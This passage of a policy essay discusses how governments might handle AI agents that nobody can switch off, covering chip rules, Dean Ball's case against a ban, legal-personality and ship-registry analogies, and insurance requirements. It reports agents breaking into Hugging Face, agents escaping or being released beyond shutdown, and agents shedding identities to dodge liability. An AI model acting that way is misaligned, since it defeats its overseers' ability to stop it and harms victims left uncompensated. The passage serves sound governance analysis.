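Existing American chip rules would do little in this case, because they target customers from restricted countries and because the chatbot's eight chips are only about 1 per cent of the threshold. The United States would need a different rule, and a reason to be as concerned about customers like the chatbot as it is about Chinese ones.

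### Ball's case against a complete ban

The AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2026 that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He distinguishes them from "rogue" agents, which act without human approval. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were rogue, but their model never left OpenAI's machines, so somebody could have switched it off. Ball expects agents that nobody can switch off to appear soon, either because they escape or because someone releases them on purpose. Some people, a few of them wealthy, have told him they intend to release such agents.

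He identifies the cost of running large models as one natural brake. He expects competition among agents to push pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level, which would make crime attractive. He therefore opposes a complete ban, arguing that it would shut law-abiding agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the war on drugs worsened the drug trade.

He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, traceable to a human user unless the agent had no owner. Authorities could blacklist an agent that committed crimes and freeze its assets. Nobody could open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing, and ownerless agents would face restrictions on buying property or operating machinery.

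Ball mostly asserts that these agents are inevitable rather than showing it, and his own point about running costs suggests that governments could keep them rare by controlling who can buy computing. His argument about incentives is better, but it applies only to agents that can earn enough legitimately to cover their costs, which the OpenLife agents could not. He also admits that nobody is close to building the identity system he describes.

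### Legal status for agents without owners

In mid-2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. According to Pearson, Milei replied that an agent could fear bankruptcy and confiscation if it values its survival or resources. Several American states, by contrast, have bills to deny AI systems legal personality.

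Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents limited legal personality, so that a court could fine an agent or seize its funds. The agent would have to carry insurance or post a bond. Anyone who enabled or profited from its release would remain liable, so that nobody could use the agent to avoid responsibility. The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "A-Corp", a company on whose behalf an AI system acts by signing with a digital key. Pearson points out that this design assumes a human owner on record, which an untethered agent lacks.

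Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag. It would be presumed unlawful, and every law-abiding company could refuse to serve it. Maritime law also lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owner is unknown, so that victims receive something. This would work badly for AI agents, because a ship is valuable and belongs to whoever caused the harm, while the server an agent rents belongs to the cloud company. A court could seize only the agent's money, which might be one week's rent.

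Pearson therefore considers requiring agents to hold capital or insurance before they can buy computing. An insurer could pay for harm that far exceeds the agent's own funds. But an agent might abandon its legal identity after a claim and continue under another. An agent that needs capital to register must also first earn it while unregistered. Pearson expects such rules to work mainly on agents that already tend to obey the law.

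Registration could also give governments a financial motive for lax enforcement, which they lack today. A country that charged each agent a yearly fee, required little capital and let it do business worldwide would, like an open ship registry, earn steady revenue while most of the harm occurred abroad. Other states would then need something like port inspections. For example, they could tell their cloud companies to refuse agents registered in countries that never act on complaints.
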